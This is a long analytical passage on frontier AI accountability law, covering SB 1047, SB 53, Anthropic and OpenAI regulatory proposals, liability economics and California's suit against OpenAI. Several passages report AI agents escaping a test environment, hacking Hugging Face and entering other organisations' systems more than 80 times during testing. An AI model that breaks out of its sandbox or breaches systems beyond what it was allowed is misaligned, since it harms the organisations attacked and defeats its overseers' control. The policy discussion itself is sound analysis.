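If a law forbids "unreasonable" risk but says little about what that means, engineers cannot tell whether their tests are sufficient. The company's lawyers decide instead, and they have reason to prefer documents that admit as little as possible. Officials can choose which companies to pursue, because almost any developer might be in breach. A company may then do better by staying on good terms with officials than by improving its tests, in which case the law would hardly hold it accountable for its safety work, even though it still answers to officials.

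Critics of regulatory discretion gained an example in June 2026. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Citing national security, it ordered the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for every customer. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts murky.

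Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, of the think tanks R Street Institute and Abundance Institute, objected that the government had acted on concerns it neither explained nor made public. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (2026), they predicted that companies would hold back new models if officials could block them without warning or explanation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government had reversed course by July. The EU had lost its access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it.

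The order came during a wider dispute. Chatham House notes that the Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first US company to receive that label. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

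The June order had consequences for Anthropic, but as far as the public could tell, it came without the questioning and reasoned judgment that Bovens's definition requires. The government used export law, and Congress had passed no frontier safety statute that might have set a standard or a procedure. The episode is therefore better evidence against unchecked discretion than against AI regulation. Thierer and Chilson drew much the same conclusion and asked Congress for a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures.

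Some vagueness is normal in law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that courts have hundreds of years of precedent on "reasonable care". But few of those precedents involve anything like a frontier model, so the first developers to face such a case would still have to guess what the standard requires.

### Forms, tests and the wrong target

A rule can also require a document that nobody is in a position to write well. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, makes this objection in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, which criticises state laws, such as one passed in Colorado, that require businesses to assess whether an AI system might discriminate. He imagines a dentist who asks a new model to help with invoices. Within a minute, the model has also designed a pricing scheme and a way to predict what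 treatment patients will need. Since these could affect what patients pay, the dentist must write an impact assessment stating the system's purpose and intended uses. But she doesn't yet know what the system can do, and she can't use it in her practice to find out until she has written the assessment, so she might well ask the model to write it.

Ball's main concern is that such laws would harm innovation by slowing the adoption of AI. The example also suggests that they could weaken accountability, because an assessment written by someone who doesn't understand the system gives a regulator almost nothing to judge. One reader replied under the essay that a dentist who understood the system so poorly shouldn't be rebuilding a business around it. The example also applies poorly to frontier developers, which know far more about their models than a dentist does. Ball said that he was not talking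 about laws like SB 1047.

A required procedure can weaken accountability by giving a company a defence. If something goes wrong, the company can point to the completed procedure as proof that it was careful. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call this "window dressing" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. One of their examples is differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting the people described in a dataset. The level of protection depends on the settings, so a law that required the technique without specifying the settings would let a company comply while protecting hardly anyone.

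Lawmakers can prevent much of this by treating compliance as evidence without making it a complete defence. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer followed it and how it compared with competitors' protocols. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". A poor protocol could therefore have counted against a developer that followed it faithfully. Studies of older industries can help to show whether paperwork produces box-ticking in practice.

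The law can keep requiring a good test after it has become useless. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. A developer could then satisfy its regulator by passing an official test that did not measure its model's real dangers. Anthropic's July 2024 letter had warned of locking the industry into poor practices. The company's own safety framework had taken months to draft, yet its first use on a product launch still exposed many ambiguities.

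One remedy is to let an agency update the tests, as New York's new office might do with its rulemaking authority. In 2024, however, Anthropic also opposed giving such powers to a new state agency, which would have had no experience building frontier models. It preferred to let companies write their own plans and make them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) conceded that transparency alone could let companies publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. It also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and the two-year mark passed in August 2026.

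Lawmakers will find it hard to address both the complaint about vagueness and the complaint about fixed tests. A statute that names exact tests is clear but soon becomes outdated, while one that requires "reasonable" testing lasts longer but leaves developers unsure what they must do. Laws like SB 53 avoid the choice by letting each company set its own standard.

Guha and colleagues add that a rule can be clear and up to date and still target the wrong problem, which they call "regulatory mismatch". For example, a government worried about biological weapons might restrict large language models. Someone seeking a weapon could turn to smaller, proprietary models, which officials would find harder to monitor, and the government might neglect gaps in laboratory safety. Officials would then know less about the danger than before, so the rule would weaken oversight as well as waste effort. The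 essay's doubts about how much language models add to the risk are dated, since they relied on what models could do in 2023, but its point about matching the tool to the harm still holds. Guha and colleagues do not reject regulation altogether. They recommend reporting of adverse events and public oversight of third-party auditors, and they advise against creating a single powerful AI agency.

### Costs that protect incumbents

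Guha and colleagues also warn that some AI rules could favour incumbents. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new competitor may be unable to afford them. If only two or three developers survived, a government that depended on their models might hesitate to penalise any of them. Thierer and Chilson quote David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant promoting fear of AI to obtain rules that suited it.

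This argument is mainly about competition, and its link to weaker accountability is speculative. A law that covers few developers also avoids much of the problem. SB 1047 would have applied only to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one that already qualified. Mowshowitz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which would be odd if they expected it to shield them from competitors. The argument is stronger against a system that requires every developer to get a license before releasing anything.

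### SB 1047

SB 1047 is the best case for testing these claims because critics attacked it clause by clause and legislators rewrote it in response. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer would have to write a safety protocol before training a large model, test the model, and not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

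The early text of SB 1047 had faults. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models of "similar general capability", but did not define that phrase. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* called the condition largely unintelligible. Developers could escape most of the duties by certifying that a model would be safe, but had to do so before training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. The Chamber was right about the exemption but exaggerated its effect, since a developer without it could still train a model under the full set of duties. The committee agreed that the clause was confusing and removed it in June.

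Other disputes were about how to interpret the text. The bill required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. Brookings replied that the text expressly ruled out any need for full or practical certainty. Legislators still changed the standard to "reasonable care", which is more familiar to courts but probably less demanding.

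Developers would also have had to certify some statements under penalty of perjury. Ball objected in *California Senate Passes SB 1047* that a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, could draft the instructions juries would use to decide whether a developer was guilty. Jurors would have had to judge the rigour of a safety protocol, on which experts disagreed. Brookings answered that perjury means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. A conviction was unlikely, but the threat of one could still have made companies more guarded in what they wrote. The final bill contained neither the perjury clause nor the Division.

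The bill's defenders conceded more over the "full shutdown" clause, which required developers to be able to switch off their models. Supporters of open-source AI feared that it would ban openly downloadable models, since a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. An amendment in June limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but one phrase still seemed to cover every large model. Brookings accepted that this wording could have misled people, and the final text removed the ambiguity.

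By August, Anthropic thought that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and that complying with it was feasible. It still worried that auditors would have to check compliance with open-ended duties such as "reasonable care". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

Many of the critics had money at stake. The big developers would have had to comply with the bill. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed it, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. ThePrint reported that Meta had warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, while OpenAI preferred federal regulation. Anthropic's position was mixed, because its amendments reduced the state's power over Anthropic, but the bill would also have bound its competitors. The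 bill's sponsors were advocacy groups. The critics' commercial interests are a reason to check their claims against the bill's text, and some of those claims hold up, including the complaint about certifying a model before it exists.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. People who believed the law had dealt with the problem might then stop asking who oversaw those smaller models. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

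The veto message therefore found the bill too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. The first criticism had some basis in the text, because officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only a new law could have lowered the $100 million minimum. A cheap but dangerous model would have been exempt. That is a reason to cover more models, since leaving the large ones unregulated does nothing about the small ones. Newsom also weakened this criticism a year after the veto by signing SB 53, which concentrates on the largest developers too. On the second criticism, Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state has to ensure safety during development because it cannot enforce limits on how people use a dangerous system afterwards.

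### When a bill fails

An overreaching bill can also weaken accountability if it attracts opposition and the governor vetoes it, because developers then remain accountable to no one in particular. In its August letter, Anthropic said that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be people associating catastrophe prevention with burdensome or illogical rules. It thought SB 1047's supporters had recognised this danger too late. After the governor vetoed the bill, California had no frontier law in force for another 15 months.

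SB 53, the more modest bill, did pass. Anthropic endorsed it because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. AI News' *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition* reported that Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its restraint. But legislators had already removed many of the SB 1047 clauses that critics disliked, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, for reasons that had more to do with its coverage than with vague drafting. SB 53 was also cut back despite its restraint, losing its audit requirement and having its maximum penalty reduced from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

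SB 1047, the heavier bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have made developers more accountable to outsiders than SB 53, the lighter one that replaced it. The attorney general could have demanded the unredacted safety protocol without suing. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, two years before Illinois will require one. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

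## The case that light rules leave developers unaccountable

SB 53 became law after its supporters gave up much of what SB 1047 had contained. Some people who wanted more think it leaves developers unaccountable. They argue that a law that only requires companies to describe their own practices provides information, but no judgment of whether those practices are good enough and no consequences if they aren't. By Bovens's definition, such a law would provide only the first of the three stages of accountability.

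Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 at the expense of safety and liability provisions. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the law a good first step but listed four things missing from it. First, nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so a breach may come to light only through journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Second, the law sets no minimum for those commitments. Third, no agency can update the duties as the technology changes. Fourth, a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use has to reduce it only as far as its own framework promises.

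The lack of a minimum standard probably weakens accountability the most. ARI wrote that nothing in SB 53 would stop a company from declaring, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Few companies would embarrass themselves like that, and a framework has to cover all ten subjects, so companies are more likely to write frameworks that sound serious but commit them to little.

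ARI was writing about a possible federal law, and its complaint about updating applies less to California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, a version that has since been replaced. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has become less satisfied with it. In February 2026, he said that the law would make a good national standard, though he expected that the audit requirement might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the incident, and Wiener called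 that a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

### From incentives to minimum duties

Supporters of binding duties argue that a developer keeps the revenue from a new model, but if the model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. The company could not pay for that harm even if a court ordered it to. A company acting in its own interest will therefore spend less on preventing such a disaster than the public would want.

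David Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, disputed in September that light rules leave developers unaccountable. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, he argued that developers already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that the market punishes models that behave unpredictably. Both pressures are real, but they are weakest for harms that would exceed what a company could pay.

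Competition makes the problem worse. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But according to Rodriguez, Astra's testers told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI has also said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who notes that the company has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

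Disclosure does little to counter these pressures unless someone can act on it. The biologist who doubted the imaginary company's tests might learn from a published summary that they were too easy. But if the company had told the truth and kept its promise, a regulator would have no breach to act on. Bad publicity might still push the company to improve, though probably not very hard if its rivals ran the same easy tests. Supporters of binding duties conclude that the law has to specify how much testing is enough, or how much risk is too much.

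That conclusion also assumes legislators or officials can write a better minimum than the companies would. Anthropic doubted this in 2024, when it opposed giving a new California agency the power to set one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed position

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's change of mind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, while transparency laws could produce the evidence for more targeted rules. He now thought the risks were "clearly here", and his main example was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests.

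Alongside the essay, the company published its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would publish a report on the overall risk from their models at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the models and the unredacted report would review the report and state publicly whether it disagreed. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue.

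Anthropic offered a range of options for blocking models. The most detailed would let an agency fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report, hired an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. This last ground goes well beyond SB 53, because it would apply even to a developer that had followed every procedure and kept every promise.

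OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the same month, was more cautious. OpenAI wanted annual audits and, once the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise, a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before release. But CAISI would only be able to recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, say how it had responded and decide for itself whether to release the model. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

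Even so, OpenAI's position had changed. OpenAI (2025) had urged Newsom to avoid duplicating rules that existed elsewhere, and it supported SB 53 only after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. As late as July 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* of "policy creep" in state laws and said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

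The Hugging Face incident came to light later that month. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules and for prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into. The Next Web reported that Lehane also wanted a national law to provide a way to pause development, which OpenAI's June proposal had lacked.

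Amodei went further on November 30 with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, lists the five things he wants in federal law:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
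- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators the kind of access that employees have, an idea Amodei takes from bank supervision.
- Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, and would block models that crossed them without the required safety and security measures.

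Much of this concerns what happens inside the company, where SB 53 requires only confidential summaries. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect developers from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that the risk reports would have much force, because he cannot see how to specify one that a determined company could not easily game.

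Anthropic has been more timid in its lobbying than Amodei has been in his essays. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but it would also have overridden some state laws and kept California's high thresholds for catastrophic risk. In a defence reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a partial translation of the June framework and said that Anthropic would revise the clause on state law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's November proposals but said that this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and he predicted that the company would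 keep opposing strong ones.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture against Anthropic to October 2025. He also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

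In his September post, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace of the field, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also argued that METR, an evaluation group Amodei had suggested as an embedded evaluator, was not independent because it had ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent. The airlines came to control the board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

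In reply to the first point, supporters of binding rules say that only the leading developers have room to slow down. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A company that slowed down by choice could speed up again whenever it liked, so its restraint would not make it more accountable.

The objection to METR is harder to dismiss. Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer would normally hire its own evaluator, and the agency's power to block a model would depend heavily on that evaluator's findings. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of "evaluator shopping". It wanted evaluators to certify their independence, and suggested paying them from a common industry fund and having an agency assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Much of Sacks's criticism would apply to a law that relied on the evaluators without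 those protections.

Some people who want stricter rules also fear capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think nobody can yet reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. Common Dreams quotes their warning that under Amodei's plan, companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Sacks suspects Anthropic wants a strong regulator that it can steer, while Bullock suspects it wants hardly any regulator. The October draft fits Bullock's suspicion better, since a company that hoped to use officials against its rivals would have little reason to make models hard to block.

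### Costs, capacity and political misuse

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, as saying that the new duties OpenAI requested in August could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom a year earlier. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

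Developers respond by proposing to exempt small companies. Lehane wanted frontier rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Hot Air reproduces the objection that Anthropic's draft bill defined frontier models by a threshold of 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. But under the June framework, a developer must also have large revenue or spending to be covered, which would exclude nearly every startup. Townhall's example of an exposed competitor is Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can afford an auditor.

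Regulators may also lack the staff to judge frontier models. In August, Sacks predicted horrible delays from federal testing, which he called a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Anthropic would rely on private evaluators until an agency could do the work. OpenAI would let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. That would prevent delays, but a Congress hostile to the rules could then remove the check by underfunding CAISI.

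A power to block models could also attract officials with other aims. Days after Democrats won control of Congress in November, Sacks predicted that they would create a federal AI department and approve models only after companies addressed complaints about "disinformation". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his view that this would lead to a "surveillance and censorship state".

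Supporters point out that the government can already block models, with fewer safeguards than they propose. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic showed this, and Sacks himself defended it for the administration the next day. Anthropic's framework proposes several limits on this power. The agency could act only on violations listed in the law, not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat comparable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly to a court. The agency could not lawfully block a model over disinformation, which is not among the four dangers.

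These limits would also slow the government down in an emergency, the situation that worried ARI. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He thinks the October draft set the bar for doing so too high. Anthropic's framework includes a possible compromise, under which the government could impose temporary restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent, but they would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period.

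Before the November election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

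## The case for relying on courts and general law

Even if President Trump's opposition keeps Congress from passing binding rules, developers must still obey older laws. Negligence, product liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law apply to AI companies much as they do to carmakers, and legislators don't have to define a frontier model first. Some people prefer this route to accountability anyway. They want developers to pay for the harm they cause and face penalties if they deceive people, while choosing their own safety measures.

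Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took roughly this position in September 2025, after he and his Delaware counterpart complained to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quotes him as saying that he leaves "the how" to the company and cares about the outcome. A law that regulates only outcomes cannot specify an obsolete test or set a compute threshold in the wrong place.

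A court is also a forum in Bovens's full sense. It can make a company hand over documents and answer questions under oath, it gives reasons for its judgment, and it can order the company to pay or to change its conduct. But most of this happens only if the case goes to trial.

### Shavell's four factors

The economic theory behind this view comes largely from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In his model (*Liability for Accidents*, 2008), a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h. It therefore chooses the best level of care for society without an official having to work out what that is.

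Under a negligence rule, which is far more common than strict liability, the company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. This can lead to the same level of care as strict liability, but the court has to know how much care was worthwhile and how much the company took. Negligence law also does little to limit how often a company engages in a risky activity. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in the standard of care. A developer that took reasonable care with each model could train as many as it liked without being liable, even if each added some risk.

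Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability, because a developer knows more about its models than officials do and so should be better at choosing precautions. This advantage shrinks when the developer doesn't understand the danger either, as when the testers of OpenAI's Astra model could not tell whether it was safe. Shavell adds that liability works well when victims can see how the harm came about. Hugging Face could trace the July 2026 attack on its systems and published a technical timeline, but a hospital treating the first patients in an engineered epidemic would probably not know that a model had helped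 to start it.

When developers can sometimes escape suit, courts can compensate by raising damages. If victims successfully sue only one time in four, a court can award four times the harm, so that the company's expected bill equals the harm it does. But someone has to estimate how often companies escape liability, and the larger award doesn't help if the company can't pay it.

Administrative cost is harder to judge. A court case costs money only after something has gone wrong, whereas an agency needs staff every year. But Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise and the potential harms run into billions of dollars, administrative cost should not decide the choice between courts and an agency.

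Ability to pay is the main argument for regulation. Shavell concluded that liability suits the risks of the typical tort, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. A frontier developer creates both kinds of risk, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot in the first case and a pandemic in the second. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, he found that neither tool is necessarily better and that using both is generally best for society. His work therefore supports suing developers, but provides little reason to rely on lawsuits alone.

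### When the harm exceeds what the company is worth

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It can choose among three levels of precaution:

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of disaster | Precautions plus expected harm to everyone | Precautions plus the company's expected payout |
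|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.2% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Basic | $50 million | 0.1% | $1.05 billion | $150 million |
| Thorough | $400 million | 0.02% | $600 million | $420 million |

Thorough precautions are best for society because they bring the total cost down to $600 million, but the company does better with basic ones. It can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so it counts only a tenth of the trillion-dollar harm when deciding how careful to be. The model leaves out that managers may want to avoid causing a disaster for reasons other than money. But if the company is motivated by money, a larger award won't make it more careful, because it couldn't pay that either. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for damages, though no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar claim.

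The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If a model caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflected the possible catastrophe, so that the developer paid for the uninsurable risk it took. Weil would also apply strict liability to some AI harms and require developers to carry insurance.

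In the example above, the harm exceeds what the company could pay by $900 billion. Suppose the same kind of failure causes 100 small accidents for every catastrophe. Adding $9 billion in punitive damages to the award for each small accident would then make the company bear the full expected cost. It would have a strong reason to fix the problem after the first such award, and probably before it.

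Courts would find the proposal hard to apply. A jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened, using evidence on which experts disagree. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would need to change that rule. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, the $9 billion award would be 900 times the compensation. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first.

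### Ball's draft statute

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, would combine the common law with disclosure requirements. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a bill he drafted for Congress, calls tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a technology that changes quickly. The bill would require companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which they would stop training or releasing a model and the name or role of an accountable executive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices.

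The draft would also help courts with the problem of many hands. Under the draft, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system should consider who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers is more likely to have that control than one that released the model for anyone to download. But the clause creates no new right to sue and doesn't change who has to prove what.

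For three years, states would be barred from imposing new duties on how developers build, evaluate or release models in four areas, including disclosure. That would probably displace much of SB 53. State consumer protection, criminal and common law would remain in force.

Disclosure and liability support each other. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety policies can help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A developer that skipped a test all its competitors ran would have to justify the omission. SB 53 could help in the same way, although legislators dropped the liability provisions of SB 1047.

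Relying on courts doesn't remove the need to write rules, however. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. They sought damages and an order requiring age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. In *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that this request "amounts to public policy". A judge who granted it would be writing product rules for millions of users based on one case, without the public hearings a legislature holds.

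### California v. OpenAI

State governments have begun to test the general-law approach. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. By November at least eight states had sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users.

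California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state over the alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI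 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state contends that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One alleged incident involved non-public data from Australian government websites.

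California wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted one violation per company for each of 80 incidents, the two companies named would owe a total of only $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement. The order for safer practices is probably the more important remedy, because it could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

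Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena around the end of September. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), says OpenAI replied with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the office several times, published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement to the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

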